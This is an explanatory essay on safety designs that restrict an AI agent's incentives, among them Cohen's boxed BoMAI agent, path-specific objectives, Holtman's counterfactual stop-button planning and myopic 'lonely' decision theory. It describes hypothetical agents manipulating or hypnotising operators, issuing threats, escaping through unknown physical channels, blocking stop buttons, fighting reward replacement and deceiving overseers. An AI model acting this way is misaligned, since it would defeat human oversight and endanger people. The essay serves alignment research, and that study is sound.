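Cohen and colleagues choose prior weights that put the harmful models at a disadvantage. A designer can't just delete those models, because a collection large enough to be sure of including the true model is too large for anyone to inspect in full.

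They represent each world-model as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine has two tapes for its working memory. One has a limited length of ℓ cells. The other is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes, when it can't output any rewards. The prior weight of a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, needing ten more cells cuts a model's starting weight by a factor of ten billion. (The 2021 version also counts the machine's internal states, since doubling their number is equivalent to adding one cell.)

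This prior favours models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Because the room is sealed, a model can predict everything that happens inside without updating its representation of the outside. After the episode, it can use the unlimited tape to compute what has changed outside.

To predict the reward for an action in episode 5, the memory-cell model has to calculate what the operator will do after leaving and whether this will lead anyone to change the cell. It must finish this calculation before it outputs the reward, so the calculation has to fit on the limited tape.

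### The proof that harmful models eventually lose

The proof requires a definition of a harmless model, which is hard to give because a world-model is a black box that may contain nothing a person would recognise as the operator or the outside world. Cohen and colleagues therefore classify a model by what its predicted rewards correspond to in reality.

A model *models* a real-world feature, such as the number the operator enters, if its rewards have the same probabilities as that feature under every possible sequence of actions. A model is *benign* if it models some feature that the agent's actions in the same episode don't affect through events outside the room. The number the operator enters qualifies, but the later contents of the memory cell don't. A model whose rewards match no recognisable feature isn't benign either.

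The safety result depends on the *Space Requirements Assumption*. Roughly, the assumption is that any model that predicts all the agent's future observations accurately enough but isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. The intuition is that an accurate model has to represent the room, and also representing relevant events outside it takes extra memory.

Given this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof combines three statements:

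- The most probable model eventually becomes, and stays, accurate enough for the assumption to apply. This follows from an earlier theorem by Hutter.
- Any model that accurate which isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. This is the assumption itself.
- If β is small, then with high probability the most probable model eventually never needs more memory than the true one.

Suppose all three hold from some episode onwards and the agent then chooses a model that isn't benign. That model would need more memory than the true one and also no more memory than the true one, which is impossible.

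The third statement is a lemma with a short proof. The proof combines all the models that need more memory than the true one into a single rival hypothesis. Data from the true environment can favour the rival by luck, but the chance that they favour it by a factor of c or more infinitely often is at most 1/c. If the true model starts with over 1,000 times the rival's weight, the data must favour the rival by more than that factor before it outweighs the true model, so the chance that this happens infinitely often is below one in 1,000. Every model in the rival group uses more memory than the true one, so a designer can make the true model's initial advantage as large as desired by reducing β.

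The theorem doesn't specify how small β has to be in practice. A very small β also means the agent needs more experience before it prefers the true model. That model uses memory too, so a severe penalty gives it much less initial weight than cruder models that use less.

### Evidence about memory

To check whether larger environments take more memory to model, Cohen and colleagues used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of mostly simple control problems. For each of ten problems, they picked the neural network agent that seemed to use the least memory among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and environment size by how many numbers describe the environment's state.

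| Numbers describing the state | Width of the network |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 (two problems) |
| 11 | 64 and 110 (two problems) |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 (two problems) |

The trend is in the expected direction, but this is weak evidence for the assumption. Several of these agents learn directly which actions are good and never predict their environment, so the width of their networks is little evidence of how much memory a world-model needs. The comparison is also between unrelated problems, while the assumption is about an environment and a larger one that contains it. Cohen and colleagues found no data on the case they need, and offer the figures mainly to show that the assumption is testable.

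In the forum discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, David Krueger objected to the intuition behind the design. An operator judging a proposal may imagine what would happen if someone tried it, so an accurate model of the operator would already partly simulate the future outside the room. Krueger suggested that a harmful model could reuse that simulation. Cohen replied that some reuse does no damage as long as the harmful model still has extra work to do, and that the operator won't imagine everything outside that matters. They were discussing an earlier version of the design, which penalised computing time instead of memory, but simulating the operator's thoughts also takes memory.

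### What might happen before the guarantee applies

The theorem shows that the agent will eventually use only benign models, but it doesn't give the number of episodes this takes. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there.

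This makes early, clumsy attempts at power less likely. But the same experience also fits the memory-cell model, in which the zeros recorded after an early exit are stored numbers that someone could change later.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether a result about the limit needed any special treatment of memory. If a harmful model leads the agent to act on a false belief, the model's prediction is wrong and the model loses weight. It can therefore cause trouble only a finite number of times, whatever the prior. Cohen answered that he wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on the agent trying dangerous actions and learning from the results. Christiano replied that the theorem established less than this, and he doubted that the design achieved it, because many things besides memory could cause similar trouble. Christiano has a point, because the theorem allows any finite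 number of attempts to seize power, and a single successful one could be irreversible.

Wei Dai suggested that the most probable world-model might contain a simulated intelligence with its own goals, which would predict the operator accurately until it had the chance to mislead BoMAI. Cohen estimated a one in five chance that models of this type would dominate under the original prior, called that very high and conceded the point. The current prior is completely different, but the theorem still doesn't rule out such a model in the early episodes.

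Nobody could run BoMAI, because it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives to make sure that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Christiano noted that the number of plans it has to evaluate also grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Cohen and colleagues compare their algorithm to minimax, an exhaustive game-search method that came long before practical programs such as AlphaZero.

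The room doesn't depend on this algorithm. A company could put an ordinary neural network in it and train the network on the reward from each episode, and the causal graph would be the same. But the theorem about what the agent eventually believes would no longer apply, and Cohen acknowledged on the forum that every practical approximation would need its own safety analysis.

### What leaves with the operator

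The agent earns reward for answers that the operator finds convincing, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this a tolerable failure because people can recover from it. If a proposed cancer treatment fails, researchers return to the room knowing more and can ask for the strongest argument against the next proposal. The 2021 paper adds a version in which two agents debate in front of the operator. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so neither can win by gaining power outside.

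Dai was less confident that such failures would be harmless. If the conversations are long enough, he thought, the best way for the agent to earn reward is probably something like hypnotising the operator, or convincing them of a world view that makes them generous to the agent. The operator might then want to spread that world view outside. This would be a side effect, since the agent gains nothing from it, but it could still do great damage. Cohen thought a catastrophe was unlikely to happen by accident when nothing in the agent's objective favoured it. He also suggested adding a second operator who watches the first and whose only power is to end the episode. Dai objected that if people keep patching the design after each manipulation and trying again, they give the agent more chances to find a catastrophic manipulation.

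The agent could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. It would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

Another commenter argued that the agent might be safe only because its operator is easy to manipulate. As long as the agent can get full reward by manipulating the operator, it has no need to try anything harder. If designers make the operator harder to fool, breaking out of the room may become the easiest way to get reward. Cohen agreed that the design would be unsafe if the agent could break out.

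### Building the walls

Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that they believe a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside a concrete box, which is inside a second concrete box with a Faraday cage to block radio waves. The gaps between the boxes are near-vacuums. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, including the operator, though Cohen and colleagues judge the operator's job to be much safer than coal mining.

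They assume that information can travel only through vibrations, pieces of matter, light and gravitational waves. Vibration is the hardest to block, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. They propose to damp the vibrations in this support and mask what remains with random noise. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, but a human body stops only about one every few years. These measures limit how many bits can escape, so the seal is very good but not perfect.

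When Cohen described the room on the forum, he said that people could shut the system down if they discovered a new channel, and that until then nobody outside could detect signals sent through it. The commenter who worried about breakouts replied that an unknown channel might move matter even if nobody was listening, and later added that a superintelligent system might understand physics better than its designers. Cohen answered that people can still assign a probability to the assumption that no other channel exists. He thought the assumption was extremely likely to hold for a person or computer in isolation with a reasonable limit on energy.

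### Feedback from the outside

The door also limits which tasks the room is useful for, because the operator has to decide on the reward before anyone outside can test the answer. Some answers can be tested inside the room. For example, Cohen suggested a machine that makes a protein from the agent's text, measures how it behaves and sets the reward automatically. A ten-year plan can't be tested this way.

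*An AI-in-a-box success model*, a forum post from 2022, defends short-sighted agents in boxes but concedes that we shouldn't expect the agents' long-term plans to work reliably. It proposes that people make the long-term plans themselves and ask the agent only for technical steps they can check quickly. In one example, they ask for a program that predicts share prices, trade with it, and reward the agent once the program has made money.

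This would give the agent a reason to write a program that works, but it would also undo the main benefit of the door. The agent's answer would affect its reward through the share market, so the agent could have a reason to manipulate it. Testing the program on recorded prices inside the room would avoid this, though a program that does well on old prices may fail on new ones.

Cohen and colleagues propose a variant of BoMAI that uses outside feedback differently. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability that it will happen. People later log the outcome, and the agent's objective is to make the operator's probabilities accurate. An ordinary agent could pursue this objective by causing the events it had led the operator to expect. This variant predicts the log as if its actions could not affect the entries, so it has no incentive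 to rig the outcomes. It still needs the sealed room, because otherwise it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

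## Objectives that ignore effects passing through the outside

The forecasting variant of BoMAI chooses its answers as if they could not affect the log of outcomes. A designer can apply the same idea to everything beyond a region's boundary. The greenhouse stays connected to the grid, the telephone network and the technician. The agent's actions can still affect the greenhouse through them, but its objective leaves out those effects, so it plans as if they didn't exist.

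### Holding the outside at its default

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a general method of this kind. The designer picks a set of variables Z that the agent should not use as a means to an end, and a default action d₀, such as doing nothing. The score of an action d is the utility it would bring if Z behaved as it would have after d₀, while everything else responded to d.

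In the greenhouse, let Z be the grid power and let the default be not calling the operator. The objective then scores a call as if the power still failed at severities 91 to 99. Calling and not calling are both worth 92 kg, so the 7.2 kg incentive to call disappears. If the negotiation also interrupts the watering and reduces the crop by 1 kg, calling is worth only 91 kg and the agent won't call.

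The proof applies the path criterion to a modified diagram in which every path from the decision to Z is deleted, which has the same effect as holding Z at its default. An agent that is optimal for the new objective behaves like an ordinary optimal agent in this diagram. It has no control incentive on Z because no path runs from its decision through Z to the utility. If the agent acts many times, the method scores one action at a time and assumes some policy for the later ones.

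The agent can still react to the outside. In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed takes the long path, because in its calculation a push never clears the way. But if the person is already in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. In the same way, the greenhouse agent would still adjust its watering after a power cut that it had no reason to prevent.

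A designer could penalise pushing people into rivers, but Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for cases where nobody can write a good penalty. To penalise influence on a person's political beliefs, for example, the designer would have to specify which beliefs the person ought to have. It is easier to remove the agent's reason to influence those beliefs at all.

### Choosing and estimating the default

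The choice of default can change how well the agent does its job. Suppose the greenhouse agent could give up 5 kg of crop to make room for a battery that keeps the lamps on through any power failure. If the default is not to call, the agent expects 92 kg without the battery and 95 kg with it, so it installs the battery. If the default is to call, it plans as though the operator had a spare line ready, so it expects 99.2 kg without the battery and doesn't install it. But its objective assumes the benefit of the spare line whether or not it calls, so it has no reason to call. If it doesn't, the real expected crop is only 92 kg.

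The designer also has to estimate what value Z would have taken. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy that people trust, using a rule for how Z tends to change on its own, or freezing Z at its present value. If the estimate depends on the agent's action, even indirectly, the incentive to control Z returns.

No experiment can directly measure the score for effects that take more than one step, because that would require a month in which the agent acted one way and the grid behaved as if the agent had acted another way. A simulator can replay the same weather with different actions, but in a real greenhouse the designer has to add assumptions to estimate the score.

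*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how a learning system can get this wrong. It criticises an earlier design by Carey and colleagues, which picks articles by predicting what users would have clicked if their opinions hadn't changed. Its own example is a game company whose algorithm chooses opponents for new players. A new player who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overrate maces and buys one. To remove the algorithm's incentive to exploit this, the company scores it on what players would have bought with their original opinions of the weapons.

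Losing to a mace also teaches the player how to use one. In all the company's data, the players who overrate maces have also learned to use them, so the data can't show whether the opinion or the skill leads to the purchase. If the algorithm attributes the purchase to the skill, resetting the opinion doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching new players with mace owners.

The greenhouse has a similar problem if its ventilation fans run on grid power. A learned model might represent the fans as causing the crop's growth and the call as affecting the fans directly. Holding the grid at its default would then leave the fans free to respond to the call, and the agent would again predict a gain of 7.2 kg. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a diagram that the agent isn't using.

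### Planning in a world where the stop button does nothing

A designer can get much the same result by changing the agent's model of the world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) separates the "learning world", where the agent acts and gathers data, from a "planning world", which the agent builds from that data with some deliberate errors. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the learning world.

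In Holtman's design for a stop button, the button works in reality but has no effect in the planning world. An ordinary greenhouse agent would give up as much as 2 kg of crop to remove a 5% risk that the technician shuts it down on day 20. Holtman's agent expects 100 kg whether or not the technician presses the button, so it would give up nothing. For the same reason, it won't prepare for a shutdown in harmless ways, such as setting timers to keep watering the plants.

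The real machine carries out the plan that scores best in the planning world, and more intelligence only makes it better at finding such plans. Some might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button stands between it and its reward. Holtman replies that this objection confuses the machine with the agent in the planning world, which is the only one with that reward function.

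Another of Holtman's designs has a terminal where people can replace the agent's reward function. An ordinary planner that makes paperclips would want to enter a function that gives an astronomical reward for doing nothing. It might fight the people at the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning. In Holtman's planning world, the function currently in the terminal scores all future steps, so the agent gains nothing by entering a new one and does better by making paperclips. Holtman calls an agent *indifferent* to a variable if replacing that variable's rule with any other would leave the agent's expected utility unchanged.

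Holtman is frank about what can still go wrong:

- The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal but not to its atoms. It might take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby.
- The agent might plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips. If the people in its planning world believe that the stop button works, the threat is more convincing once they can't reach the button. The agent then has an indirect reason to block access to it.
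- In some simulations of a design like the one with the terminal, people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. This can affect the agent's real behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee.
- The agent might build a second agent to help it. A stop button in the helper would not serve the goal, so the helper probably wouldn't have one. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved.

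The last problem could arise if the greenhouse agent started a separate program to run the pumps just because it was convenient. The technician's switch would then stop the agent but not the pumps.

### Ignoring effects on other agents

Both methods rely on the designer to choose what the agent should ignore. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a rule that covers every other agent at once. Under ordinary causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. Under "Lonely" CDT, it does the same, but first cuts the last arrow in its causal diagram on every path from its decision to another agent's decision, or to a later decision of its own. It predicts those decisions from a guess about what it will do, which stays the same whatever action it is considering.

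The grid operator is an agent, so the rule cuts the arrow from the call to the operator's decision. If the fixed guess is a 50% chance of a call, the greenhouse agent expects 95.6 kg whether it calls or not. The rule doesn't cut the other path through the grid, where the lamps' changing load shifts the voltage, because no agent's decision lies on that path. The rule therefore protects the operator from manipulation but doesn't produce control closure.

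The rule's main purpose is to prevent deception. A deceptive system behaves well in training because it expects its overseers to react to bad behaviour. A lonely agent doesn't believe that its actions affect its overseers' decisions, so it has no reason to deceive them. Hubinger explained in the comments that the aim is an agent that misbehaves after release only if it also misbehaves in training, where people can see and correct it.

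This makes the agent much less capable. According to the essay, a lonely agent can't even ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't believe asking will make a difference. Holtman noted in the comments that if a person provides the reward, every action looks equally good to the agent. If the reward comes from a sensor, such as a scale under the plants, the agent may still do its job well while losing much of its incentive to manipulate people nearby.

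The rule also needs a model that labels the agents. If the model represents the grid operator as a network of neurons, none of which is an agent by itself, the rule cuts nothing and the AI may be willing to deceive the operator. The rule doesn't stop the AI from interfering with the effects of people's decisions either. One commenter pointed out that the AI could swap the wires of two buttons without influencing which button a person presses.

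Another objection is that the agent's beliefs become inconsistent when it plans. Suppose it considers burning a kite that someone is flying. It has to assume that this won't affect what the person decides to do, so it might be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Holtman replied that the model will still produce a score, perhaps by predicting that the person will act as if they are flying an invisible kite. But he agreed that a strange enough model could lead to useless or dangerous plans.

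Hubinger accepted the inconsistency because he had a narrower use in mind. A lonely agent could imitate HCH, the imagined hierarchy of people answering questions, which would only require matching its output to what HCH would say. The commenter doubted that this avoids the problem, because an accurate simulation of people may itself contain agents, and a lonely agent would ignore how its adjustments affect them. Hubinger acknowledged that this was a real concern. If an efficient simulation has to contain agents, the rule may fail even at the task it suits best.

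### An AI that cares only about an abstract room

Stuart Armstrong's essay *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* proposes an AI whose preferences concern only what happens in an abstract model, not in the real world. Designers write an extremely detailed model of a sealed room containing a person with cancer, medical equipment and a month's supplies. The AI looks for commands to the equipment that leave the simulated person alive and free of cancer, and people then study its solution to see whether it would work on real patients.

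Armstrong expects the AI's first solutions to exploit gaps in the definition of "alive and not having cancer", probably by killing the patient. The designers can then improve the definition and run the model again, which is much easier than correcting such a mistake in a hospital.

A commenter objected that the AI might still try to take over the real world to stop people from giving its simulated patients cancer. The commenter argued that the AI's motivation includes the real world for as long as the real world can affect the simulation. They gave the example of an AI that has to win an online shooting game, which could look up its opponents' real names and distract them with embarrassing facts about themselves, even though its goal lies entirely within the game.

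Another commenter replied that the task in Armstrong's room is a very large formal problem, like factoring a number or finding the shortest path through a maze, and is not like a video game connected to an AI. The designers give the AI a fixed model, and the AI only searches for a series of actions that does well in that model.

Each commenter is right about a different kind of machine. The objection is correct if the room is a program that runs while the AI acts and the AI's utility depends on what that program eventually computes. The computer's power supply, its memory and the people who can edit the program then all affect the utility. The AI could gain by protecting the power supply or changing the memory, just as the greenhouse agent could gain by calling the grid operator.

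The reply is correct if the designers fix in advance a mathematical function that scores every sequence of commands, and the AI compares sequences using only this function. No event can change the value of such a function, just as no event can change the factors of a number, so full closure holds. A power cut might stop the search, but it can't change any sequence's score.

The AI must also not choose real actions to help its search succeed. Whether a sequence has a high score is a mathematical fact, but whether a computer prints such a sequence depends on electricity, people and the machine's computing power. An AI that wanted the computer to print one would have reason to control those things. Armstrong also wants to keep the AI from caring about future runs, for example by resetting it. Otherwise, its actions could affect its utility through the people who edit the model between runs.

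Because of this closure, the AI can't learn from reality while it works. Armstrong assumes an almost perfect model of a person, which would require at least an emulation of a whole brain, and says that using a worse model is an unsolved problem. Several readers also found it disturbing to give an AI a simulated patient who might be conscious and in pain.

A crop raises fewer problems. The agent could search a fixed model of plants and lamps for the best 30-day schedule, and a simple controller could then follow this schedule in the real greenhouse. The agent would have no reason to influence the grid or the technician. But if the model omitted mildew, the best schedule might keep the air so damp that the real crop rotted. The staff could keep correcting the model until they liked the resulting schedules, but Armstrong warns that too many rounds of correction become an optimisation process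 of their own. This process would select for schedules that people approve of, whether or not they are safe.

### What happens to things the agent has no reason to change

Even when one of these objectives works exactly as intended, it only removes a reason to act. None of these designs penalises side effects, the changes an agent causes without gaining any utility through them. (Penalties on an agent's impact are a different approach.)

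Removing an agent's incentive to manipulate someone can make some side effects more likely. Suppose a greenhouse agent with an ordinary objective needs the technician to repair a pump on day 25. It then has a reason not to fumigate the greenhouse against insects on day 10 while the technician is inside, since poisoning the technician could prevent the repair. If its objective instead holds the technician's condition at a default, the agent has nothing to gain from manipulating the technician. But it also loses its reason not to poison them, because it still expects the repair on day 25.

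Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties that a part of the world can have. It is *manipulable* if deliberate influence can easily cause harm, and *stable* if unintended influence is unlikely to cause harm. They compare something with both properties to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Their method suits such cases because it removes the motive for deliberate influence, though it does not limit unintended influence.

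Stability is hard to prove, though a single example can disprove it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also note that if the articles users find most interesting happen to radicalise them, a system whose only objective is to show interesting articles will radicalise users without any incentive to do so.

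Stability can also depend on the number of agents. The lamps of one greenhouse barely affect the grid. But if a million greenhouses on the same schedule each switched on one kilowatt of lamps in the same second, they would add a gigawatt of demand, about the output of a large power station. The grid might then fail even if every agent's objective ignored it perfectly.

Holtman gave an example of both the benefit and the limit in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's essay. A website suggests five articles in turn, and users leave if they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking on an article about cats and a 40% chance of clicking on one about pandas, but anyone who clicks on a panda article becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda articles bring an average of 2 clicks, compared with about 0.97 for five cat articles. A system that ignores its influence on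 opinions calculates only about 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it chooses cats. But if every available article changes people's opinions, their opinions will change whatever the system's objective is.

### Tests on trained systems

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation. They protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the site, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Across 100 runs, users' interests changed less than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. The method added less than 15% to the training time.

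Interests still changed, however, even when the system chose articles at random, because the simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations speed up the change by showing users the same topics more often. The experiment also helps explain why rotating learners between environments had worked badly in this simulation. Rotation reduced the change at first by slowing learning, but later increased it by making the recommendations more accurate.

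Path-specific objectives still seem to lack a published test on a large language model, but current language-model agents do cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and recorded an unauthorised side effect, such as a message to the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the task was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. Models that completed a similar share of their tasks differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they caused side effects, so a model's completion rate is a poor guide to the damage it does.

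These figures don't show how often an agent did something unauthorised because it helped with the task and how often it did so by mistake. A path-specific objective could help only with the first kind of case. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), another benchmark for language-model agents, includes a comparison that could separate the two. It gives agents permission to take a certain action and varies only whether the action is useful for the task. If an agent had learned to ignore what it could achieve through that action, it should be equally likely to take it either way.

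The closest recent success in training indifferent agents made them indifferent to how long a game lasted. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid worlds where pressing a button changed the game's length. Their reward function encouraged agents to do well in a game of any given length but to have no preference between lengths. The agents learned both almost perfectly, choosing between longer and shorter games more or less at random. But they were trained to be indifferent only to length, which wouldn't stop an agent from interfering with anything else outside its region.

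## Why an agent with a local goal may want outside information

The conditions and designs so far concern what an agent could gain by changing something outside its region. An agent can also gain by learning about something there. The soil laboratory's record has no effect on the plants, but the greenhouse agent could grow a larger crop by reading the record.

### What the soil record is worth

Suppose the greenhouse soil is equally likely to be either of two types, and each type needs a different fertiliser. The right fertiliser yields 100 kg of crop and the wrong one yields 60 kg. The agent can't tell the types apart, but the laboratory tested the soil last year and filed the result.

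Without the record, either fertiliser gives an expected crop of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 kg. With it, the agent always chooses the better fertiliser and harvests 100 kg. The record's value of information is therefore 20 kg. In general, a variable's value of information is the best expected utility the agent can achieve if it observes the variable before deciding, minus the best it can achieve if it doesn't.

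This value is never negative, because an agent can ignore what it observes. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives the geometric reason. Let p be the probability that the soil is the first type. One fertiliser then yields 60 + 40p kg on average and the other yields 100 − 40p kg. The agent picks whichever yields more, so its best average yield forms a V when plotted against p. At p = 0.5 the agent is at the bottom of the V, with 80 kg, and the record moves it to one of the two ends, with 100 kg. Because such a curve is always convex, information can't reduce the average yield. As the paper's title indicates, information is also worth more to an agent that has another decision to make. If the right amount of water also depended on the soil, and getting it right brought a separate gain, the record would be worth more than 20 kg.

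A less reliable record is worth less. If the laboratory's result is right 90% of the time, an agent that follows it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 kg, so the record is worth 16 kg. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) states that, in general, perfect information about a variable is worth at least as much as imperfect information about it.

One can also measure the value as a ratio, as *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) does. The accurate soil record then has a value of 1.25, because it raises the expected crop from 80 to 100. The paper's example is a buyer who can't tell a good used car from a lemon, for whom perfect information has a value of 2. The soil record would also have a value of 2 if the wrong fertiliser killed the whole crop.

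### Why the criterion is weaker than the one for control

In the diagram for this example, arrows run from the soil type to both the record and the crop, and from the fertiliser to the crop. No directed path runs from the record to the crop. As long as the agent can't read the record, altering it or destroying the laboratory wouldn't affect the harvest, so the agent would gain nothing by doing either.

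What connects the record to the crop is their common cause, the soil. A variable needs only this kind of statistical connection to be worth observing, whereas it needs a directed path to the utility to be worth controlling. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows a variable X to have positive value of information if and only if:

- a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node, and
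- the decision and the agent's other observations don't d-separate X from every such utility node.

X must also not be an effect of the decision, since an agent can't observe the consequences of a decision before making it.

If either condition fails, the agent can ignore X. It is harder to prove that X can be useful when both conditions hold, because information can change a forecast without changing the best decision. After seeing a record of last month's rainfall, the agent might expect a smaller crop whichever fertiliser it uses. Everitt and colleagues therefore construct a model in which the information changes the decision. In the simplest case, X copies a coin flip, and the agent gets 1 point if its decision matches the coin. Seeing X raises its expected score from half a point to 1 point.

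*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of something worth observing but not worth controlling. A program recommends how many calories a person should eat to get fit, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. Exercise also makes gym clothes dirty. Looking at the clothes could reveal exercise that the tracker missed, but the program would gain nothing by making them dirty without exercise.

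The greenhouse in the soil example can have full closure, since the soil is inside and nothing outside affects the crop. Under full closure, an agent gains nothing by controlling the outside. In this example, though, the record is outside, and the information in it is still worth 20 kg to the agent.

Even a variable with no connection to the soil can be worth knowing. Suppose the laboratory files its result in code, as a 0 or a 1, and a randomly chosen key kept elsewhere determines which digit stands for which soil. The coded entry is worthless by itself, and so is the key, but together they are worth 20 kg. The key and the soil both affect the entry, so once the agent knows the entry, the path from the key through the entry and the soil to the crop is open. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* notes that the value of several pieces of information together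 can be more or less than the sum of their separate values. The greenhouse has examples of both:

| What the agent observes | Expected crop | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 80 kg | – |
| The coded entry alone | 80 kg | 0 kg |
| The key alone | 80 kg | 0 kg |
| The coded entry and the key | 100 kg | 20 kg |
| One plain copy of the record | 100 kg | 20 kg |
| Two plain copies of the record | 100 kg | 20 kg |

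A designer who looked only for outside variables related to plants would therefore miss others the agent could use, such as keys and passwords.

But information can be valuable even when an agent can't get it. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot who would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. To predict whether the greenhouse agent will do anything about the record, we need to know whether any of its decisions can affect what it can read.

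### How a wish to know becomes a wish to control

Once the agent can read the record, the diagram has an arrow from the record to the choice of fertiliser. This creates a directed path from the record through the fertiliser to the crop, so full closure fails and the record can have value of control. If the record is right 90% of the time, making it fully accurate would be worth 4 kg.

Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish influencing a variable to get better information from influencing it to improve the outcome directly. The calorie program would gain from better tracker firmware because a more accurate step count would improve its recommendations. An agent that values a variable only for its information wants that variable to be accurate. The greenhouse agent has no reason to falsify the soil record, since it would be misleading itself.

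It may still have reason to control how the record reaches it. So far the agent has made one decision, and the choice of fertiliser can't affect a record that the agent has already read. Now add an earlier decision. On day 1 the agent can ask the laboratory for the record, and on day 3 it chooses the fertiliser. The record arrives in time with probability 0.9 if the agent asks and 0.5 if it doesn't. This adds a directed path:

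request → delivery → fertiliser → crop

If the agent asks, it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98 kg. If it asks but the delivery is what it would have been had the agent not asked, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90 kg. The difference of 8 kg is the agent's instrumental control incentive on the delivery, calculated the same way as the 7.2 kg for the power supply.

This incentive exists only if the agent will use the record. If it would apply the first fertiliser on day 3 regardless of what it read, it would expect 80 kg with or without the delivery. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) state the general condition in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. An agent can intentionally manipulate a variable through its own later decisions only if each of those decisions receives, along the path, an observation with positive value of information.

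In the same way, the agent can have reason to influence anything the delivery depends on. It may have reason to persuade the clerk who approves requests, keep the telephone line working and delay a planned deletion of old files. If the technician intends to disconnect the line on day 2, the agent has reason to prevent that too. Its goal still concerns only the crop, and it doesn't care what happens to the laboratory once it has the record.

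The value of the information limits how much the agent would give up for it. If the channel affects the crop only by telling the agent the soil type, securing the channel can't be worth more than 20 kg. The incentive to secure it also ends when the record arrives, because the agent then knows the soil type and loses nothing if someone cuts the line. If the channel instead carried daily weather forecasts, the agent would have a reason to protect it for as long as forecasts could improve its decisions.

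### What is proved for several decisions

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* extends the criterion for value of information to some agents that make several decisions. It covers "soluble" diagrams, in which the agent still knows everything from its past that matters to its current decision. The test deletes the arrows from useless observations one at a time, because each deletion can make another observation useless. The result, called the minimal reduction, doesn't depend on the order of deletion. If the arrow from an observation to a decision remains, that observation has positive value in at least one model with that diagram. Otherwise, it has no value in any such model.

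Proving that a surviving arrow can matter was difficult because later decisions can make earlier observations unnecessary. If the greenhouse agent reads the record on both day 1 and day 3, and can still correct the fertiliser on day 3, the day 1 reading may be of no use. The proof therefore requires another model with the same diagram in which the earlier reading does matter.

The proof gives the later decision a task of its own. In this task, the agent earns a point for correctly reporting one digit of a hidden number, and its earlier decision determines which digit it will see. To be sure of the point, the agent has to report which digit it saw, and this reveals its earlier decision. The model can then include a second point for an earlier decision that matched the observation. For longer chains of decisions, the proof links many such tasks in a tree and solves them from the last decision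 backwards.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent's observations of its own past decisions, because the test can give the wrong answer for them. For example, an agent that always sets the lamps to the same level on day 1 doesn't need to check the lamps on day 3, even if, according to the diagram, checking could help.

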